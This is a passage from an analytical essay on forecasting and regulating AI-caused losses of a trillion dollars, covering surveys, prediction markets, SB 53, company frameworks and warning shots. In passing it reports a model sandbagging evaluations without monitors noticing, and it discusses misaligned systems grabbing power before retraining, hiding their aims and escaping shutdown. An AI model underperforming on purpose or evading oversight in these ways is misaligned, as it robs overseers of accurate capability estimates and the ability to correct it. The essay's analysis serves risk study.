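The simulation can't produce a catastrophe by chance either. Murray and colleagues fit the damage per attack to a distribution with a fixed maximum, and the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average attack, not how much damage varies between attacks. An expert can be confident that the average victim loses between $0.3 million and $1.5 million and still think that one attack in a million would cost billions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks, and recommend modelling the tails separately.

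The most destructive of the nine scenarios is an attack on a large American electricity company that cuts off about a million customers. The attackers want to cause billions of dollars of damage but hold back for fear of retaliation. A trillion-dollar version would need attackers who didn't care about retaliation, and modeling it would require a way to estimate how the loss spreads through the economy.

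In principle, the method could estimate the chance that an attack shuts down a national payments system. A separate economic model would then be needed to estimate the resulting loss. Murray and colleagues think the method also suits biological weapons and loss of control over AI, though loss of control has no baseline without AI. They do not claim it suits diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects over time, which include some of the most likely ways AI could cause a trillion dollars in damage.

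The models also assume that attackers have AI without any safeguards and that defenders don't respond, which biases the loss estimates upward. Leaving out methods of attack that nobody listed biases them downward. Attackers adapt to new defences, so cyber risk models built on past data quickly become obsolete, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out.

### How errors multiply

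Suppose attackers must complete four steps to cause a trillion dollars of damage: get into a payments system, stay hidden, destroy the backups, and block the repair. For simplicity, assume each step has an 18% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.18⁴, or about 0.1%.

| Estimate for each step | Chance that all four succeed |
|---|---|
| 12% (a third too low) | 0.02%, or 1 in 4,800 |
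| 18% (correct) | 0.10%, or 1 in 950 |
| 27% (half as high again) | 0.53%, or 1 in 190 |

Two experts who put the chance of an unprecedented event at 12% and 27% would probably feel that they roughly agreed. But if they differ by that much on each of four steps, their totals differ by a factor of 26. If the right answer at each step were 18%, each expert would be off by a factor of 1.5 per step and about five in total. Random errors of that size would typically change the total by a factor of only about two, because some would be too high and others too low, and they would partly cancel. That doesn't happen when the same person is too alarmed, or too relaxed, about every step.

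Treating the steps as independent can be a much bigger mistake. Suppose that one group of attackers in ten is highly skilled and has a 90% chance at every step, while the other nine have a 10% chance. The average for each step is still 18%, but the chance that a randomly chosen group succeeds at all four is

0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 6.6%

This is 63 times the figure for independent steps. A group that has got in is more likely to be skilled, so its chance of success is 50% at the second step, rising to 82% at the third and 89% at the fourth.

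Dependence can also make an attack less likely. For example, attackers who move fast enough to destroy the backups may reveal themselves. And if three ways into a system each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66% if they are independent, but only 30% if all three rely on the same missing security update.

Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the attackers have got that far. That is the right question, but in the example above the correct answers would be 18%, 50%, 82% and 89%, which few people would reach by intuition. Their simulation also draws all its values from one expert at a time, so a pessimist's estimates stay together. But it doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although an easier crime would presumably attract more criminals.

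### What surveys have asked

The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. The paper also reports that people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50% to nearly the same question. Neither group is typical, because its members chose to attend a talk or answer a survey about AI risk.

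Another question in the 2023 survey was about AI that outperforms humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction.

Some people inside the AI companies give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* (September 2026). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects others, including Marcus Williams of OpenAI's reported figure of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These forecasts provide almost no information about a disaster that costs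 a trillion dollars and leaves nearly everyone alive.

The survey closest to that range is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing such an outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. They estimated that five risks would still exceed 10% with practical safety measures in place.

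Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the top result as a one-in-five chance of outcomes including mass harm that "could kill millions". But a $100 billion loss with no deaths would also count. At $14.2 million per death, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, 142 times the $100 billion threshold, so the experts may mostly have been forecasting smaller disasters.

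The percentages are also hard to combine. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The risks overlap a great deal (an AI-designed weapon could fall under several), so the true total is lower, but the survey doesn't show by how much. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The panel isn't independent of the other estimates in this field, since Trout and Murray are both co-authors of the paper and many of its co-authors served as experts.

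The 21.5% gives a rough estimate for a trillion-dollar loss. If a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, the chance is about 2% over five years. If it is a third as likely, the chance is about 7%. Both figures treat the whole 21.5% as the chance of a financial loss from a single event, which probably overstates that chance.

### What the markets have priced

On Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet works as a probability. Metaculus collects forecasts without betting. The LessWrong post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compared questions from both sites around early 2025, and some of those questions have later prices.

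| What AI would have to cause | Deadline | Probability | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of damage, counting each death as $10 million (Manifold) | End of 2030 | 71% | October 2025 |
| $1 billion of damage or 100 deaths, through a malfunction (Metaculus) | Before 2032 | 80% | October 2025 |
| $200 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths, through a malfunction (Metaculus) | Before 2032 | 40% | October 2025 |
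| $100 billion of damage or a million deaths (Manifold) | Before 2030 | 32% | About early 2025 |
| $1 trillion of damage or a million deaths (Manifold) | Before 2070 | 44% | About early 2025 |
| The death of a tenth of humanity (Metaculus, from two questions) | 2100 | 13% | About early 2025 |

Only one of these questions mentions a trillion dollars, and its rules don't clearly exclude a fall in share prices. One reader of the post asked whether the drop in technology shares after DeepSeek's announcement should count.

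The 40% forecast from Metaculus is weaker evidence for very large losses than its $200 billion threshold suggests, because a thousand deaths would also be enough, and those come to only $14 billion. A few crashes of AI-piloted airliners in one incident could resolve the question as yes with losses far below a trillion dollars. The forecast has risen quickly, though, from 25% when the post appeared.

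Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has much clearer rules. The damage must come from a single event that would not have happened without AI, and swings in share prices generally don't count. The AI must also be more than a research assistant, so a pandemic that terrorists planned with a chatbot's advice might not qualify. The market's forecast can change a lot in a few months. The probability of such an event by the end of 2026 fell from 34% in July 2025 to 25% in October.

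Many of the larger questions have too few traders for their prices to be reliable. At one point, market prices implied a 56% chance that AI would kill at least 10,000 people and a 55% chance that it would kill at least 1,000, which is impossible because any event that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* had three traders in December 2025. Its top category covered everything above $100 billion or 100,000 deaths within three days, so it didn't distinguish $100 billion in damage from $1 trillion. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* a million deaths had eight traders, whose bets together implied a 78% chance by 2100. Traders also have little reason to correct a bad price on a bet that pays out in 2070, or on a bet about extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect.

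### Experts or trained forecasters?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. After months of debate, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2%.

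By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. But AI progress surprised the superforecasters more. They had given the AI advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*.

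The case for trusting superforecasters is that they have shown they can turn vague evidence into good probabilities, and that they didn't choose their profession because they were worried about AI. The experts in the tournament were far more likely than the superforecasters to have attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks seriously. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next year or two, where expecting little change is usually right. If AI progress is fast, that habit could make them underestimate disasters, as they underestimated AI progress.

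Experts know more about how an attack would work, but that knowledge doesn't necessarily help them judge its probability. Before the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, both experts and skilled forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. So the experts' better record on AI progress is a reason to trust their forecasts of what models will be able to do, but only a weak reason to trust their forecasts of how much damage will follow.

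Trained forecasters also disagree. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published six members' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which ranged from 1% to 40%. The group combined them into 9.7%, while a plain average would have been 17%. One member multiplied a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years by a 70% chance that it would then kill a million people, for an estimate of 28%. Because this calculation has only two steps, the result depends almost entirely on the forecaster's beliefs about superintelligence.

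Records of accuracy are unlikely to settle whose forecasts of rare disasters are right. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. The chance of getting through a century without one is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. A century without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1, even though the estimates differ tenfold.

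### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar cases whose frequency they know. Without any AI catastrophes to count, they can use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event next year as 1 ÷ (n + 2) if it hasn't happened in n years.

| Start of the count | Years without a trillion-dollar disaster of this kind | Estimated chance next year |
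|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 17% |
| First major internet worm, 1988 | 38 | 2.5% |
| First commercial computers, about 1951 | 75 | 1.3% |

The estimate changes 13-fold depending on the starting year, and there is a decent argument for each choice. The rule also measures only how little experience we have, so it gives the same chance for a disaster that costs $100 trillion, which has never happened either.

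Another option is to count trillion-dollar disasters from any cause. There have been at least two since 2000, the financial crisis of 2008 and COVID-19, or about 8% a year. If AI were a decisive cause of one such disaster in ten, the yearly chance would be 0.8%. That seems a more sensible starting point than the table, though the one in ten is a guess, and that share should rise as more of the economy depends on AI.

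### A question worth asking

Filling the gap in forecasts between a billion dollars of damage and extinction would take little extra work. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute already asks experts, superforecasters and the public about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, a smaller AI harm event, and losses from cybercrime. It could ask the same people about single events costing at least $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion by the same date. The questions would have to specify the value of a death, which years of lost output count and how much AI must have contributed, and exclude falls in share prices.

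Each probability could be no higher than the one for the next smaller loss, so any increase would reveal a careless answer. How quickly the probabilities fell would also show how heavy a tail each forecaster expects. Several events above $1 billion might well happen within a few years, and forecasters who predicted those well would deserve somewhat more trust about a trillion-dollar event, though their accuracy might not carry over to losses that large.

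## Damage thresholds in law and company policy

A damage threshold is a level of harm at which a law or policy starts to treat a risk differently. When American lawmakers set one in dollars for AI catastrophes, they usually choose $1 billion, a thousandth of a trillion. California's SB 53, the country's first law on the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, has been in force since January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the damage must be to property and come from a single incident.

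New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators amended it in 2026, and the New York State Senate's text now uses California's figure of more than 50 people. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* states that the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California had also lowered the figure in SB 53, from more than 100 victims in an earlier draft analysed by the California State Assembly, and both states kept the $1 billion threshold.

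The US Department of Homeland Security's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* had already set a threshold of $1 billion in economic losses for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event in 2011. The $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use is the same amount in today's money. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a $500 million threshold for some kinds of harm.

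Companies have set their own thresholds much higher. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and expressly adopts no legal definition. For new biological and chemical weapons, though, it gives events at least as bad as COVID-19 as a comparison.

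| Rule | People harmed | Money | How many times larger a trillion dollars is |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Mass casualties | $500 million | 2,000 |
| SB 53, California | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | 1,000 |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | 1,000 |
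| US national risk assessment, cyberattack on data | No figure | $1 billion | 1,000 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No figure | No figure | |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About 1 to 5 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, new weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 | Less than 1 |

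The EU code takes its definition of systemic risk from the EU's AI Act, which refers to significant effects on the European market, public health, safety or society that can spread at scale. Anthropic's comparison to COVID-19 is the only entry above a trillion dollars, since the pandemic cost about $14 trillion in lost output alone.

Disasters that cause a billion dollars of damage are fairly common. The American weather agency NOAA counted 27 weather and climate disasters of at least that size in the United States in 2024, and NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage each cost several billion dollars. There is still a good argument for a low threshold, because a model that can help cause a billion-dollar disaster can occasionally help cause a much larger one, especially if losses have a heavy tail.

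### A trillion-dollar event outside the law

A trillion-dollar AI disaster might not meet the billion-dollar definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both laws cover only certain kinds of events. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

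A blackout caused by an AI grid controller misreading a frozen sensor would probably fall outside both laws, even if it cost a trillion dollars. Nobody would have built a weapon, and the controller would not have committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. An attack on the grid might also fall outside both laws if a human hacker directed the model at every step, because a person would be overseeing the model.

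The word "property" could also exclude some large losses. The payments attack in Lloyd's scenario would cost at least $2.2 trillion in lost output, but it could do so without destroying or stealing anything. The earlier draft of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which seems broader. Under the final wording, a court might decide that lost sales don't count. The attack would then meet the definition only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, which is quite likely in a long outage.

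### What follows from crossing the threshold

SB 53's threshold determines which risks a company must plan for. Large developers must publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, a requirement that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates applies to five to eight companies. These developers must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. New York requires identical plans, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

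None of these duties becomes stricter as the possible damage rises from a billion dollars to a trillion, and California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation in either case. If a company takes the larger risk more seriously, it does so because of its own policy, legal advice or conscience.

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) attributes these terms to a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to convince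 a federal judge in Washington.

So far the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* explains that the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Those two commitments apply regardless of how much harm a company's models could do, which avoids arguments about thresholds, but TechSpot points out that the pact relies largely on the companies policing themselves.

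OpenAI uses its threshold mainly to sort risks. It closely tracks only capabilities that it can measure and that could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself currently meet these criteria. An AI system's ability to slowly spread on its own and acquire resources doesn't yet meet them, so OpenAI studies it in a less demanding "research" category.

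### Why developers test for abilities

Developers can't wait for a trillion dollars of damage to learn whether a model is dangerous, so they replace the damage threshold with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they must add safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, matched levels of ability with levels of protection. Similar company policies later became a basis for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The EU code requires companies to define risk tiers by what a model can do.

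Some capability thresholds are several steps away from any damage. A model crosses one of Anthropic's if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Neither would hurt anybody directly, but dangerous abilities could then arrive faster than the company can prepare for them.

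The effect of a capability threshold also depends on what the company does after a model crosses it. Anthropic once committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In its current policy, it separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is serious, but every competitor can make it, and a threshold that each company will respect only if the others do may not restrain any of them. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

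### How OpenAI applied its "Critical" rating

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 is the clearest example of how a company turns a damage threshold into a test. OpenAI started from a threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars and considered how a cyberattack could cause that much damage. It concluded that one malicious person who could break into nearly any software might do so by hacking military or industrial systems.

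OpenAI then specifies the ability such a person would need from a model. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

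On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model to get that rating.

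Under the framework, the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the newest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which now uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. The pause was partly a response to the rating and partly a response to the break-in at Hugging Face.

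Astra came out on 3 September with stronger safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. So the threshold appears to have delayed its release by weeks and made it more expensive to run, which is more than most voluntary rules achieve.

The weakest part of the process is the step from an amount of damage to the ability needed to cause it. The framework supports this step with a short argument about what an attacker could do, without estimating how many attackers there are, how often they would succeed or what they would destroy. OpenAI's separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. That damage threshold is at least a hundred times lower, but the document's top tier for cyberattacks has almost exactly the same wording as the Critical level, so the lower threshold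 made no difference to the ability that OpenAI tests for.

This may not be a mistake, since a model that can break into many critical systems could probably cause either amount of damage, depending on who used it. But it means the Critical rating isn't an estimate that Astra could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, let alone a probability that it will.

The tests also assume that the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without monitors noticing, at least when testers told it to. There is no sign that it did so in the cyber tests, and its scores there were too high for this to be a worry. Doing badly on purpose could matter more if a later model scored just below the threshold. OpenAI's compliance framework partly accounts for this by treating a single test result as a minimum for what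 a model can do.

### How much risk is acceptable

A damage threshold doesn't specify how likely the damage must be. SB 53's "foreseeable and material" risk could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating both the amount of damage and its probability. For example, a risk threshold might prohibit an AI system from raising the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

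Regulators in other industries already set targets for the probability of severe accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, aims to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core at or below 1 in 10,000 a year.

A company could work backwards from such a number to a capability threshold. Suppose a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar cyberattack. If 20 groups a year would try to misuse it, and safeguards stop 99% of them, then

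20 × 1% × q ≤ 0.0001

where q is the chance that a group with full access to the model succeeds. The highest acceptable value of q is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The capability threshold is then the level of ability at which q reaches 1 in 2,000. If the safeguards stop only 90% of the groups, q has to stay below 1 in 20,000, so a company with weaker safeguards must stop at a less capable model. (All these numbers are invented.)

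The calculation lets people see which assumption matters and argue about it. But no experiment can measure a 1-in-2,000 chance of an event that has never happened, and the estimate for each step can be wrong by a large factor. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and base most of their decisions on those. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved, and they think governments have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

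A government setting an acceptable level of risk would need a different probability for each size of loss. Suppose it accepted a 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar AI disaster. British safety regulators have generally accepted an accident with ten times as many deaths only if it is ten times less likely. Applied to money, that would allow a trillion-dollar disaster once in 100,000 years. Dutch rules for hazardous industry have required the probability to fall a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, which would allow a trillion-dollar disaster once in 100 million years. The choice between the two rules depends on whether one huge disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total damage. For losses that could bring down banks or governments, the stricter rule seems closer to right, though no one could show that an AI model met it.

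### Damage and the pace of adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a different kind of damage threshold. They ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might prove dangerous. In their model, people learn about the danger over time, and gradual adoption is best.

A much simplified version shows where the threshold comes from. An industry should adopt the technology if

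yearly gain > chance that it is dangerous × yearly chance of disaster if it is × damage

With a gain of $20 billion, a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous and a 5% yearly chance of disaster if it is, the expected loss equals the gain at a threshold of $800 billion in damage. An office-software industry that could do $10 billion of damage should adopt the technology, while a power industry that could do $1 trillion should wait. If other industries adopt it and ten years pass without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 37%. This raises the threshold to about $1.1 trillion, so the power industry can adopt it too.

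Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. In the example, the power industry would gain $20 billion a year but expect to lose $25 billion. If the technology became twice as productive, both figures would double, to $40 billion and $50 billion, so the case for waiting would be twice as strong.

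Firms that don't have to pay for all the damage a technology causes will adopt it too early, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that one rule for every industry helps but usually isn't enough. SB 53 regulates the developer of a model but has no comparable rules for the industry that installs it. Their result is hard to apply to AI mainly because the technology keeps changing. Ten years without serious damage from one system are good evidence about that system but only weak evidence about a much more capable successor.

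### Harms just below the line

Harms below a damage threshold are usually covered by other rules. This answers a complaint that can be made about any threshold, such as TechSpot's joke that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently don't matter under Anthropic's draft bill. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control over a model if it injures even one person. Under the EU code, a company has ten days to report a death once it knows that its model was involved. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many harms smaller than its threshold.

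The complaint is stronger against the draft bill itself, because no other federal agency could suspend a model's development or release. No federal agency could then act against a model below the $1 billion threshold, even if the model caused $900 million in damage every month.

Disputes about attribution affect thresholds less than they affect the classification of a disaster afterwards. A company that tests a model before release doesn't have to prove that AI caused anything, but it does have to decide what the model adds compared with some baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. For new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

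Inflation gradually makes a fixed damage threshold stricter. At 2.5% a year, a billion dollars in 2050 will be worth about what $550 million is worth today. Lawmakers could prevent this by adding one sentence that indexes the threshold to prices. Even if they don't, a change of less than half over 24 years is minor compared with the tenfold disagreements in estimates of AI damage.

Many small harms are harder to deal with. If a subtle flaw in one model slowly costs thousands of companies a trillion dollars in total, the "single incident" that SB 53 requires is hard to identify, and OpenAI's framework might exclude the harm because people could repair it. But a law that dropped the single-incident requirement and added up every harm from a popular product would class many ordinary products as catastrophic. Cars, for example, kill about 40,000 Americans a year. The EU's definition is better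 suited to widely spread harms because it covers risks that spread at scale without requiring one incident. A legislator who also wanted a numerical threshold could count all losses from the same flaw together.

A threshold like $1 billion is usable even though nobody can predict whether a disaster would cost $0.9 billion or $1.1 billion. Companies only have to decide whether a plausible disaster would cost roughly $1 billion or more, and most of the pandemics and cyberattacks that worry them clearly would. Anthropic acknowledges that without more specific standards, companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A rough figure at least lets an outsider check whether a company has left a trillion-dollar risk out of its plan.

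## Whether the first catastrophe would come as a warning

The first AI catastrophe to cost more than a trillion dollars could serve as a warning only if people survived it. After a payments outage that cost $2 trillion, governments would have the chance and the motive to make another one less likely, but if the first catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

In AI safety, a "warning shot" is roughly a survivable disaster that points to a worse one, though definitions vary. One definition, from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, is "a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk", meaning the risk of extinction or permanent ruin. By that definition, warning shots always help, because a disaster that everybody ignored wouldn't count as one. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term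 for a public display of misalignment that doesn't end humanity, which excludes a pandemic that terrorists start with an AI system's help. It seems clearer to count any survivable AI disaster as a warning and to ask separately whether people respond well.

If all AI disasters came from the same heavy-tailed distribution, smaller ones would very probably come first. Under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, one in ten disasters above $100 billion also exceeds $1 trillion, so on average nine disasters between those amounts would happen before the first trillion-dollar one. With an exponent of 1.5, the average would be about 31. The calculation fails if the most dangerous AI systems behave differently from weaker ones, and people disagree about whether they would.

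### Clumsy failures or none at all

The more hopeful view is that damage grows with capability, so AI systems will cause recoverable disasters before they can cause an irreversible one. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives several reasons to think a high-profile warning is more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, though it doesn't claim that one is likely. Companies often retrain and replace their models, so a misaligned model that expects to lose its current aims might make a clumsy grab for power while it still can. Models' abilities are also uneven, so one that is brilliant at hacking may misjudge something else it needs to get right and fail in public.

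*Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one able to kill everyone would also be able to avoid a failed attempt that gave people time to shut it down. They also don't expect damage to grow smoothly with ability, because a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They allow that weaker systems may cause disasters, but they expect people to get used to each slightly better attempt at escape. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that an early attempt may even look harmless and reassure people.

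Both views could be right about different systems. A model much weaker than a superintelligence could do a trillion dollars of damage, because people could misuse it to start a pandemic, or one bad update could stop thousands of firms. The first trillion-dollar AI catastrophe is therefore more likely than not to be visible and survivable. But people may learn little from it about systems that hide their aims. Even a long record of clumsy failures wouldn't show whether some systems are hiding their aims, since people only see the failures that AI systems don't manage to hide.

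### An argument against delaying the first failure

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argue in *AI Safety* (2024), subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", that under certain assumptions people shouldn't even try to delay an early failure. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall, and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. Chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a probable death. For AI, the argument has four premises:

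1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide a safety measure than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, 10,000 deaths amount to $142 billion, so the first failure could cause far less than a trillion dollars in damage.

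Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failure this year would cost $100 billion and the cost doubles every year. A measure that delayed the failure by four years would raise its cost to $1.6 trillion.

People who are optimistic about safety deny the first premise. In the example, the measure would need at least a 94% chance of preventing the failure for good, since a 6% chance of losing $1.6 trillion is an expected loss of about $100 billion. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get that good, because it depends on fallible people and devices, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage requires no precision. They add that if AI strengthens attack and defence equally, even a brief lapse in defence could be enough for a catastrophe. These are good reasons to doubt that safety can be guaranteed, but they don't show that failure is certain, as the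 premise requires.

The second premise is false if people can limit the damage from a failure, for example with backups that no AI system can reach. Cappelen and colleagues do not oppose ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs. But they argue that such measures can also delay failures or encourage companies to build stronger systems, and that no measure can reverse deaths.

Another reply is that the argument covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though the first attack would then kill 15 times as many people. They class this as a challenge to the third premise, but it seems to refute the second, because the outcome is better when the first disaster is larger.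 They answer that in the AI case nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen, and an early one might help prevent them.

In the invented example, if a failure happened every year and nobody changed course, the five failures would cost $3.1 trillion, nearly twice as much as the single delayed one. Unlike a climber, AI companies don't start again from the ground after a fall, because their models stay as capable as they were. Refusing the chalk therefore helps only if the first fall makes people stop climbing or climb much more carefully. And if people are willing to stop, they could do it before anyone gets hurt. The argument doesn't count against limiting AI's power, since such a limit would make the third premise false, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence.

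### What past disasters changed

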